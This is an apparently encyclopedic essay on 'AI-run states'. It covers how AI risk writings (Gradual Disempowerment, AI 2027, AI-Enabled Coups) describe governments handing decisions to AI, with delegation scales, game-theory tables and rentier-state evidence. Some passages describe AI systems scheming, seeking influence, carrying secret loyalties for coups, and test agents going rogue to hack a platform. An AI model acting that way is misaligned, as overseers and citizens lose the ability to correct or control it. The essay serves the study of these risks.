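# AI-run states: how AI risk scenarios say governments would hand over decisions, and how that compares with the record

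## What an AI-run state is, and which writings describe one

An AI-run state is one in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems make most administrative and policy decisions, formally or in effect, whoever holds office. Policy decisions set rules, and administrative decisions apply them to individual cases, such as one person's tax bill. Ministers in such a state could still sign the laws, and citizens could still vote. No country fits this description in 2026. The idea comes mainly from writing on the risks of advanced AI, which describes governments handing over one task after another until the people in office can no longer do the work themselves or overrule the systems that do it.

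The words "in effect" matter because a minister who signs every order a system produces, without the time or staff to check any of them, holds the office but does not make the decisions. Giving software a title is little evidence that it makes decisions. Albania announced an "AI minister" called Diella in September 2025, but the decree that followed made the prime minister responsible for it, as Kayser-Bril reported in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*.

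### Five levels of delegation

Governments can give an AI system a small part of a decision or all of it. Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury applies for a disability benefit, and a caseworker at the agency must decide whether he meets the legal test. The agency could use AI at any of five levels.

1. *AI informs.* The caseworker asks the system what the rules say about back injuries, or has it find every mention of lifting and standing in two hundred pages of medical notes. She then decides and writes the letter herself.
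2. *AI drafts.* She makes up her mind, and the system writes the letter with the reasons, which she corrects.
3. *AI recommends.* The system goes through the file and proposes a refusal, with grounds. Nothing happens to the claim until the caseworker makes a decision, and she may go the other way.
4. *AI decides, subject to a person's approval.* The system produces a finished refusal, which goes out when she confirms it. To depart from it she has to open the file and justify herself; to accept it she has to click.
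5. *AI decides alone.* The refusal reaches the claimant though nobody at the agency has looked at his file. A person comes in only if he appeals.

The scale describes formal arrangements, and practice can drift away from them. A caseworker with sixty files a day may accept every recommendation she gets because of automation bias, the tendency to take a machine's advice without enough checking. She still formally makes the decision, but the claimant gets the same result as if the machine had decided alone.

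The same scale applies to the minister considering whether to tighten the legal test. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of how a state might become AI-run. It describes a scenario in which politicians turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law already is. All of this counts as "recommends" on the scale, so a state could become AI-run at the top without a law giving a machine the power to decide.

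Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, point out that a leader who wants to change what a government does must at present win over or replace many civil servants. If software did their work, the same leader could turn a welfare programme against one group "with a single prompt change". Power would then move to whoever writes the instructions. As long as that person really chooses the policy, the country is an autocracy that uses AI rather than an AI-run state, but it might be hard to tell from outside whether that person or the software is deciding.

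How far up the scale a government can go depends on what AI can do, which is often discussed using three terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people at such work. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks and acts on other systems with little human direction. In the benefits office, an agent would request the missing hospital record, check the claimant's earnings against the tax register and schedule the payment.

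### From Dubarle's machine to a slow loss of control

Doubt about who would really be in charge is as old as the idea of an AI-run state. On 28 December 1948 the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*, as Triclot (2010) recounts in *La machine à gouverner*. Dubarle's article, which the French campaign group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), imagines a "machine à gouverner", a machine to govern, that would collect data on production and markets, use average human psychology to work out what was likely to happen next, and find the most favourable move. Dubarle thought of government as a mathematical game with many players and incomplete rules. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player everywhere and could, without using force, leave everyone else to choose between ruin and co-operation. He did not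 expect it soon, because people change how they play once they see the results; the Gallup poll had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election. He thought predictions would hold steady only if the masses did not understand the game or agreed to leave it to a few privileged players. Wiener's reply appears in the 1954 revision of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He wrote that the machine was "far too crude and imperfect" to take control of humanity by itself, and that the danger was that some people would use it to control the rest, which is close to what Schneier and Sanders fear. The first half of this answer depended on how poor the machines of the day were, and Wiener saw that limit. A few pages later he warned that a machine that can learn is in no way obliged to decide as people would have decided.

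Later writers considered how people could lose control without anyone seizing it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included among the possible ways humanity could come to ruin a "whimper" in which evolutionary competition slowly erodes what people value, and which might be impossible to stop once it began. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how this could happen. Minds copied into computers outsource arithmetic to a specialist module, then language, then decisions about their own lives, and these more efficient minds outcompete those that prefer to do their own thinking. Governments hardly figure in this scenario, but they do in *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). He argued that machine learning is good at pursuing measurable goals, so it will reduce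 reported crimes more readily than actual crime, and produce laws that seem to help more readily than laws that do. People will correct the measures for a while, until human reasoning can no longer manage the corrections. He also warned that training might produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Once police, bureaucracies and armies are automated, leaders might find that "despite their nominal authority they don't actually have control".

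### An argument and a forecast

Writing since then falls into two main groups. In the slow scenarios, governments and firms adopt AI step by step for ordinary reasons, and people gradually lose influence as a result. In the fast scenarios, superintelligence arrives first, and AI is running governments within months.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, from January 2025, is the main statement of the slow version. The term means that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps of AI adoption, with no sudden takeover. No AI system needs to plot anything for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues stress that each system could do exactly what its users asked while the institutions around it drift away from what people want. They present this as an argument in six claims, paraphrased below.

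1. Economies, cultures and states at present give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will last.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human work and thought in order to function at all, and this gives people a hold over them that is easy to overlook, because it has never been absent.
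3. If AI supplies the work and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and what institutions produce may drift from what people want.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others. Economic power buys influence over regulation, for example, and favourable regulation brings more economic power.
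6. If several institutions drift far enough together, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends most on the second claim. If elections alone were enough to keep a government responsive, it would matter much less who did the clerks' work. Kulveit and colleagues support the claim with evidence from history and from rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. An obvious objection is that states that depended entirely on human soldiers and officials have committed genocide, so dependence cannot protect people much. Kulveit and colleagues reply that dependence still left people some influence, and that regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. This reply claims only that dependence limits how bad things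 can get and for how long, which is easier to defend than the claim that a state treats people well because it needs them.

They also challenge the hope that one institution will rescue people from another. If AI took most jobs and the state supported everyone out of taxes on AI profits, people would depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer need their taxes. Like the man with the back injury, most of the country would be waiting for a decision on a payment they cannot do without.

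The best-known fast version is *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Eli Lifland (a highly ranked forecaster) and colleagues. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027, and the United States government spreads it through the military and policymaking. The group spent nearly a year on the predictions before the blogger Scott Alexander turned them into a narrative. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described *AI 2027* as rigorously researched science fiction. Kokotajlo said on the podcast of the legal-affairs site Lawfare that it was a "scenario forecast", one of many possible futures, which the group thought the likeliest but which was sure to be wrong in a number of ways.

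The forecast and the six claims therefore have to be judged on different evidence. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, that counts against the forecast but not the six claims. If a country stopped needing its citizens' work and still served them just as well, that would be strong evidence against the six claims but would barely affect the forecast.

The families overlap. People hand over authority willingly in the fast story too. In the darker of its two endings the AI schemes, but its wide deployment is, according to the summary of AI 2027, "what the humans wanted to do anyways". In the other ending, a small committee of company leaders and officials holds power through an AI that serves them, which is almost exactly what Wiener feared. The slow story may also unfold fairly quickly. In the comments under his 2019 post, Christiano conceded that its account of gradual decline was misleading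 on this point, since the whole period might seem brief to an onlooker. He guessed that perhaps a year or so would pass between people losing any ability to steer society and an outright takeover by robots.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees to which people could lose influence. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off and keep their formal rights, but have less and less influence on outcomes. Such a state might look like a success, with lower crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections continue and oversight boards still meet, though the boards struggle to follow what the AI systems do and may need further AI systems to review it for them. The man with the back injury might well get his money sooner than he would today, but no one he could vote for would be able to change the rule that set the amount.

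In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms from the systems that govern them. The state works to preserve itself and treats citizens as an inconvenience to be managed. The law is too complicated for anyone to navigate without an AI, and officials, or the systems that have replaced them, regard human involvement as a source of error or a security risk. If the man's payments stopped, he could not find out why and would have nobody to complain to.

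Bostrom had made a similar distinction in 2004, between beings that competition drives to extinction and beings whose numbers don't fall but whose share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. He thought the milder outcome would also be a disaster, because of everything the survivors would never get to do. Not everyone will agree, since most people have very little influence over their government now, and many might trade it for a state that worked. The stronger reason to care about losing influence is that people use it to put things right when a comfortable arrangement turns bad.

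A state might also stay in the milder condition only briefly. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied to Christiano that in-between cases looked unstable to him. He argued that people whose AI systems were fairly trustworthy would use them to repair the damage, while people who could no longer reverse things would go on to lose nearly everything. But he could also imagine a lasting patchwork in which AI systems controlled the United States and China while Japan's people still controlled Japan.

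The scenarios leave four questions open. The first is why a government would delegate so much when nobody forces it to. Kulveit and colleagues point to rivalry between states, cheaper administration, and the appeal to rulers of staff who never disobey. The second is what citizens would lose if services improved and they kept the vote. The third is whether a government could reverse the delegation. Christiano told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that it could not do so once the delegation was large enough, because almost everyone doing anything would by then be an AI system with no wish to go back. The fourth is how soon this could happen. The six claims do not depend on a date, but the forecast's date for superintelligence is about a year away as of December 2026.

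## Why governments would delegate: competition, cost and control

The three incentives Kulveit and colleagues describe (rivalry, cost and obedient staff) differ a good deal in strength. Rivalry is the only one they argue would leave a government no real choice.

### Rivalry between states

Rival countries would first delegate the decisions where speed or scale gives one an edge over another. Kulveit and colleagues name military applications, economic planning and diplomacy. Suppose a country's network defenders need an official's permission to disconnect a port's computers, while the attacker's software can act without it. The defenders will often be too late, and someone will propose dropping the requirement. The first state to delegate benefits, along with its armed forces and suppliers, but only until its rivals follow. The delegation then remains even though the advantage is gone.

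The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave the general form of this argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that people can choose how to use a technology, but that over long periods economic and military competition narrows their choices. MacInnes and colleagues (2024), in *Anarchy as Architect*, apply the idea to how states organise themselves internally. They argue that some forms of organisation produce more wealth and military power than others, and that technology affects which ones do. In their account, states live under anarchy, meaning that no government stands above them to protect them from one another, and stronger rivals conquer or coerce those that don't copy the more effective forms. Those forms therefore become compulsory, whether or not the people living under them like them.

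History gives some support to the idea that competition would push governments to delegate to AI. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had competitive advantages over other ways of organising politics, partly because reforms such as common weights and measures went along with a greater capacity to wage war. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states, which meant more competition. But a government can adopt a technology without letting it decide anything. *War, Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* adds that competition speeds up centralisation only where states already have reasons to prefer direct rule. If AI follows the same pattern, rivalry would speed up delegation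 that rulers already wanted and do much less where they did not want it.

### A two-state example

A small example shows when rivalry forces a government to delegate. States A and B each choose whether to leave a set of decisions to people or delegate them to AI. A state that delegates alone gains an advantage worth 5, and its rival loses 5. Any state that delegates also loses 2 because it gives up some control over its own affairs. If both delegate, the advantages cancel and each loses 2.

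| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: 3 |
| **A delegates** | A: 3, B: −5 | A: −2, B: −2 |

A does better by delegating whatever B does, getting 3 rather than 0 if B keeps people in charge and −2 rather than −5 if B delegates. B reasons in the same way, so both end up at −2 when both could have had 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game-theory example of two parties who each choose sensibly and both lose by it. If the advantage is *v* and the cost is *c*, delegating is the better choice, whatever the other state does, exactly when *v* is greater than *c*.

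Weak rivalry reverses the result. Between two friendly neighbours, the advantage might be worth only 1. A state that delegated alone would then get 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get if neither delegated. If its neighbour had already delegated, it would get −2 by following and −1 by keeping people in charge. Both states would therefore keep people in charge without a treaty.

If the rivalry is strong, an agreement can also prevent delegation, provided that inspectors can check compliance. Suppose both states promise to keep people in charge, and a state caught cheating suffers sanctions worth 4. If inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, the expected penalty is 3.6, which is more than the 3 gained by cheating. If they catch only half, the expected penalty is 2, which is less than the gain. But inspectors can count missile silos much more easily than they can tell whether an official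 is weighing a recommendation or just clicking to approve it. States could probably verify limits on particular weapons or large computing centres, though it is hard to see how they would verify that each other's officials were making decisions themselves.

The table also assumes that a state gains as much by getting ahead as it loses by falling behind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead describes states as competing to protect themselves, not to dominate. Such a state might gain only 1 by pulling ahead but still lose 5 by falling behind. It then does best by matching its rival, whether the rival shows restraint (0 against −1) or delegates (−2 against −5). Mutual restraint and mutual delegation can therefore both last, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) starts from the same defensive view of states and argues that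 racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. It also points out that a state unaware of what AI could do for its rivals would have no motive to race.

Whether a government delegates depends on the size of the cost *c*. A government that believed it could take the decisions back at any time would estimate *c* as close to zero and delegate even under mild competition from a rival.

### Cheaper administration

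In a benefits agency, like the one handling the claims of the warehouse worker with the bad back, the pressure to delegate comes from the budget rather than from foreign rivals. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials get tired and go home, whereas software can work through the night, apply a new regulation almost at once and treat cases more consistently. It may cost a lot to install but less to run than a staff of officials. The finance ministry gains, as do the suppliers and any claimant who gets a correct answer sooner. The United Arab Emirates has set a target for moving government work to AI.

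An agency looking for savings would start with decisions it makes in large numbers from facts already in its databases, such as whether a claimant's earnings are over the limit. Decisions that require reading two hundred pages of medical notes would come later. Kulveit and colleagues also describe how private employers stop training people for jobs they expect to automate, a habit that could easily spread to agencies. An agency that stops recruiting trainee caseworkers because software is due in three years will by then have too few caseworkers to do without it.

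The saving shrinks because the agency pays for installation up front, has to handle appeals against wrong refusals, and loses much of the time the software saved when a person seriously checks its decisions. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, also doubt the larger promise. Their essay was published under the claim that even AGI does not offer the prospect of a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

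### Why an inefficient ministry can survive

The selection argument is much weaker inside a government than between governments. A firm that falls far enough behind its competitors goes bankrupt, but an agency answers to courts, the legislature that sets its budget, unions and voters, and none of them will close it for being slower than its counterpart abroad. If it takes six months to settle a claim that AI could settle in a day, claimants will complain, but they cannot take their claims to another country. A court may insist that an official give reasons, and a minister may fear one publicized wrongful refusal more than a long queue that gets no coverage. A ministry can go on like this for decades, and rivalry between states will affect it only if its failings weaken the whole country.

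Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related objection to Kulveit and colleagues, which is that their scenario includes plenty of feedback that speeds delegation up but none that slows it down, as if people would not organise against the change. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the later rioters who attacked threshing machines. These are awkward precedents, since Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. A better point is that many of the workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. The union of American screen and television writers, for instance, demanded rules on AI in 2023. Civil servants also fit the description of such professionals well.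 Jedlička also expects countries to move at different speeds, with the European Union's protections for workers softening the shock there. But the resistance would itself be opposed by a bloc of people whose livelihoods depended on AI.

The usual reply is that the protection lasts only in normal times. In a war, a legislature may suspend the procedures that kept officials involved in decisions. A government that cannot pay its caseworkers may let software take over their files, though it may also struggle to pay for the software. Some emergencies may move too fast for officials. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that much of the governance of advanced AI would be "built in a state of crisis". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported the lecture and noted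 that a hacker had used AI agents that month to breach more than a hundred company websites.

Past emergencies only partly support this reply. Wars have tended to make bureaucracies larger, because rationing, conscription and new taxes all needed clerks, and only people could do that work. With capable AI available, the state could expand its activities as much in the next emergency without adding staff. That is a reasonable conjecture, but the older cases can't be used to test it.

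### Officials who do not resist

The third incentive, control, appeals to rulers. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems, if successfully controlled, do not build independent power bases, take bribes or challenge authority out of personal conviction. A ruler gains staff that will carry out any order. Officials lose out, as do the people they would have protected by refusing an order.

A ruler with this motive would start with the work where a refusal or a leak does the most damage, such as monitoring opponents, choosing whom to audit and deciding which cases to prosecute. Policing and soldiering would follow once machines could do them. Elected leaders feel some of the same temptation. A new minister whose officials keep raising legal objections to a plan may well come to see them as the problem, the situation that worried Schneier and Sanders.

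The argument depends on the condition "if successfully controlled". A ruler who replaces officials with software no longer has to worry about officials disobeying, but has to trust the company that built the system and hope that no foreign intelligence service breaks into it and that it follows its instructions as intended. The Harvard Crimson recounts a failure of control in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's test agents went rogue and hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A leader who fears coups has good reason to be careful with such systems. Jedlička observes that the Chinese Communist Party's hold on society lets it control the spread of AI more tightly. So a government with much to gain from obedient AI officials may also be among the slowest to trust them with anything important.

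In democracies, the more reliable check is to take the choice to delegate away from the leader. If the law requires a named official to decide, and the courts strike down decisions that no official made, a minister gains little by using an AI system to avoid officials' objections.

### Delegating because the decisions would be better

Governments might also delegate to get better decisions, a reason the arguments above leave out. Today, two claimants with the same injury may get different answers because different caseworkers handled their claims. An AI system could give both the same answer on the same day, and neither claimant could bribe it.

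Some people in the industry take this reasoning much further. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and others as believing, roughly, that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical. Proponents compare this to driving, arguing that if statistics show driverless cars are safer, people should drive far less, if at all.

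The comparison works for cars because nearly everyone agrees on what a car journey should achieve, and anyone can count the crashes. People disagree about how strict the test for a disability benefit should be, because they disagree about who deserves help and who should pay for it. AI could apply a strict or a generous test more evenly than caseworkers do, but its accuracy would not help a government choose between them. The same consistency would also spread mistakes, since a system that misreads the rule wrongs everyone, not just the people whose files one caseworker handles. Bribery might also continue, because the people who set the system's instructions would be more valuable targets than any clerk.

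### The dispute of November 2026

These arguments became a public dispute on 25 November 2026, when the news site Axios published Mills's report. Mills, citing people familiar with internal discussions, wrote that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Mills also mentioned a company slide from several years earlier, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

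Mills contrasted these views with statements by rival executives, who did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* conference that month.

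Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Castro reports that he compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, saying that a central authority might decide faster but that this would not justify giving up self-government. This directly answers the case for delegating on the merits, because it holds even if the machine's decisions are better. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft took Amodei's side, while Axios stood by its story.

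The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, several of which Mills had listed. In February Amodei told the *New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. His 2024 essay suggested that in one possible future economy, AI systems might hand out resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people. *All Watched Over* (2026) objects that this makes AI the parent and people the children, though it acknowledges that he wrote with deep uncertainty. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. His remarks show that he is willing to hand over more to AI than his denial alone would suggest, though not that he wants AI to rule.

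His defence rests on separating government by AI, which he opposes, from letting AI finish a task such as designing a drug or driving a car, which he often favours (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). The distinction is clear enough for cars and drugs, but much less so in a benefits office. Software could handle the refusal of a back injury claim from beginning to end, but that refusal is also a use of state power over a citizen. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario consists largely of steps like this, each of which a reasonable person could call a task.

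It is unclear how many people hold the handover view, since Mills relied on unnamed sources. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) offers some independent support. Teslo wrote it three weeks after moving to San Francisco, where she found that many people regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One of them, who builds AI at a large laboratory, told her that he would prefer a different outcome but could see no other. Ball calls this attitude the "silent consensus" and says he despises it. He says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

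The companies' statements are weaker evidence of what anyone believes, because all of them were selling AI to a worried public and Anthropic had listed its shares only the week before. OpenAI did at least go beyond a slogan in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, in which Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also write that countries have a growing security interest in having the most capable systems, and that interest is the pressure most likely to break such limits.

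Ball's case for optimism is that the change has been slower than believers in the silent consensus would have predicted. He argued at Harvard that if they had known five or ten years ago what AI can do today, they would have expected far more unemployment by now. His evidence comes from the labour market, so uptake in government needs to be measured separately. He also conceded that he could be wrong, and said that if companies run by AI begin to beat companies run by people, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

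## What changes when a state needs its citizens less

The slow scenario depends on what happens when a government hands its work to AI and needs fewer people to do it. Kulveit and colleagues say people have influence over the state because they pay its taxes, serve as its soldiers and police, and staff its offices. A government that treats them badly enough gets less of all three. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence may matter more than elections. It also constrains dictators, though weakly, because they need at least enough willing people to staff the secret police.

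### How rulers came to bargain

The historical side of the argument comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, whose *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) explains representative government largely as a by-product of war. European rulers fought constantly and needed men, food and money. Most of these had to come from people who could hide them, refuse to hand them over or revolt. Seizing them was slow and expensive, so rulers bargained. They called assemblies to approve taxes, confirmed the privileges of towns and accepted limits on what they could demand. After the French Revolution, states replaced hired soldiers with mass armies of their own citizens. This required far more from ordinary people, and over time states gave them more in return, including pensions, schools and votes. Kulveit and colleagues add the cases of South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments had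 to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after about two generations.

Tilly's history also shows a weakness in the argument, because being needed helps people only if they can withhold something. Russia's rulers needed their peasants badly, but got what they needed by letting landlords force it out of them. Tilly also thought that many of the states founded after 1945 had obtained weapons and money from foreign patrons or from exports, so their armies grew strong without a comparable bargain with the population. AI could be a domestic source of the same independence.

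### Taxes, soldiers and laws

Most governments get most of their revenue from taxes on people's work and spending. They therefore gain when people are educated, healthy and employed, and they rely on most taxpayers to declare their income fairly honestly. If AI did most of the work, the profits of the companies that own or use it would replace wages as the main thing to tax. Resentful taxpayers could still hide income or work less, but this would hardly affect a government that got most of its revenue from a few dozen companies.

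In security, AI would replace soldiers, police officers and intelligence analysts. Kulveit and colleagues describe two checks on government that would weaken: a government cannot do too much harm to the groups its forces come from, and those forces can refuse orders. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. But refusal often fails. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and other commanders led them instead. The chance that many soldiers or police will refuse at once protects people, and a ruler with autonomous weapons would not face that risk. Revolt, the last resort, would also become harder if surveillance systems could identify its organisers before it began.

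*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a sudden seizure of power. Anyone attempting a coup has always needed many people to go along with it. The paper describes three ways AI could remove that need. A head of state could deploy systems openly loyal to him, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others then install, or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself. A ruler or company executive who noticed that he no longer needed other people's consent could attempt such a coup without any gradual change beforehand.

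The law depends on people for their judgement, so it would change in a different way. The caseworker handling the back injury claim may notice that the rules on sitting and standing make no sense for a man who has to alternate between them, and she can interpret them generously or complain to her superiors. Kulveit and colleagues expect this discretion to shrink as AI drafts, interprets and applies rules that people can no longer follow unaided. This is the least convincing of the three cases, because officials use their discretion to be petty as well as kind, and the claimant would have AI too. Free AI advice covering every rule might make him better able to challenge a refusal than he is now, as long as a court could still overturn it.

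### A treasury's revenue as wages shrink

A simple example shows how much tax revenue could change. Suppose a country has a yearly income of 1,000, of which workers earn 600 and the owners of capital (shares, land and buildings) receive 400. The treasury takes 30% of wages, 20% of capital income and 10% of all spending. Workers spend everything they have left after income tax, and owners spend half. Labour's share of income then falls from 60% to 30%, while total income and tax rates stay the same.

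| Source of revenue | Labour's share 60% | Labour's share 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 180 | 90 |
| Tax on workers' spending | 42 | 21 |
| Tax on capital income | 80 | 140 |
| Tax on owners' spending | 16 | 28 |
| **Total** | **318** | **279** |
| **Part that comes from workers** | **70%** | **40%** |

Revenue falls by 12%, a manageable loss. The treasury could close the gap by raising the tax on capital income from 20% to about 26%, or by waiting for AI to make the whole economy 14% larger. The bigger change is that the share of the budget that workers supply falls from 70% to 40%, or to 35% if the tax on capital goes up.

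Workers have also lost 210 in take-home pay. If the state replaced all of that pay and kept its other spending the same, it would have to tax capital income at about 54%. Owners would then keep 320, the same as at the start, and workers would be no poorer. But half of workers' income would now be a payment that the legislature could cut.

Taxing the remaining wages harder would not restore the old position. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of national output:

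(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε describes how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 1, the ceiling drops from 37.5% of output to 23.1% as labour's share falls from 60% to 30%. Reaching the lower ceiling would require a 77% tax on all wages.

In the United States, labour's share of income is already at a record low. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Corporate profits rose by $206 billion in the same quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

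The 49.6% leaves out what self-employed people earn, so it does not mean that the country is a third of the way from 60% to 30%. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a separate official series, begun in 1947, that measures pay as a share of the output of businesses outside farming. That share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) compares this with 63.9% in early 2000. Much of that decline came before AI could do anyone's job, so AI can't be the whole explanation and may so far be a small part of it.

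### What oil money did to governments

Rentier states already get by without taxing their people's work. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) recounts that the economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in 1970, when he applied it to states that receive substantial rents from abroad. Hazem Beblawi added in 1987 that the money must go straight to the government and that only a few people can be involved in producing it. Both men blamed such governments' weak accountability on the fact that they don't need to raise taxes.

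In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine base their warning about AI on this comparison. They argue that once AI can replace most workers, governments and companies will stop getting a return on schools, salaries and welfare, and so will stop paying for them. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil states still need people to run the wells, the army and the ministries, and have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. At present, most rich countries are funded very differently from oil states. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD member's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

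Political scientists have long disputed whether oil makes governments less accountable. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, including outside the Middle East. He found some evidence for three explanations: oil governments keep taxes low and buy support, they can afford stronger security forces, and growth from oil does not bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy.

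Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that countries differ in many ways that could make them both dependent on oil and undemocratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they therefore followed individual countries over long periods, with some data going back to 1800. They found no tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as they grew more reliant on resources, and in many versions of the test they found the opposite.

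Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, then reran the analysis on the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. Before then, they found little sign of a curse. Afterwards, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate when only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person counted as oil producers. They attribute the change to governments receiving more of the money. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries, and then governments nationalised the industry.

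Much else in world politics changed after 1980, so the timing alone cannot establish the cause. But oil in the ground did little harm until the ruler could spend the proceeds, which fits the dependence argument better than the idea that oil is simply a curse. For AI, this suggests that a state will start to resemble an oil producer if it succeeds in taxing its AI companies, and will be short of money if they book their profits abroad.

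Later work mostly supports the link. Ross cites a statistical review of 29 studies that found a negative effect of oil on democracy, and he notes that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully moved to democracy since 1960. But he says researchers have not agreed on how the effect works. Thad Dunning found an exception in Latin America, where oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their neighbours, a result that *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes as closer to a blessing than a curse.

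Governments with oil money do not always neglect their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to name Oman as a country where most people live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog explain generous welfare in such states by rulers' fear of revolt. If they are right, Oman's people had influence over their ruler that did not depend on taxes, and AI-run security forces could take that away as well.

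### A rich democracy is not Equatorial Guinea

Most of this research asks whether dictatorships become democratic. For people in democracies such as Denmark or Canada, the more relevant question is whether a democracy that stops needing its workers will stay one, and the evidence on that is more reassuring. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei) finds that sudden resource income has no effect on democracies, though it does affect some autocracies. Ross describes the wider research as unsettled. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and others find that it can help bring democracies down, mainly in poor and middle-income countries.

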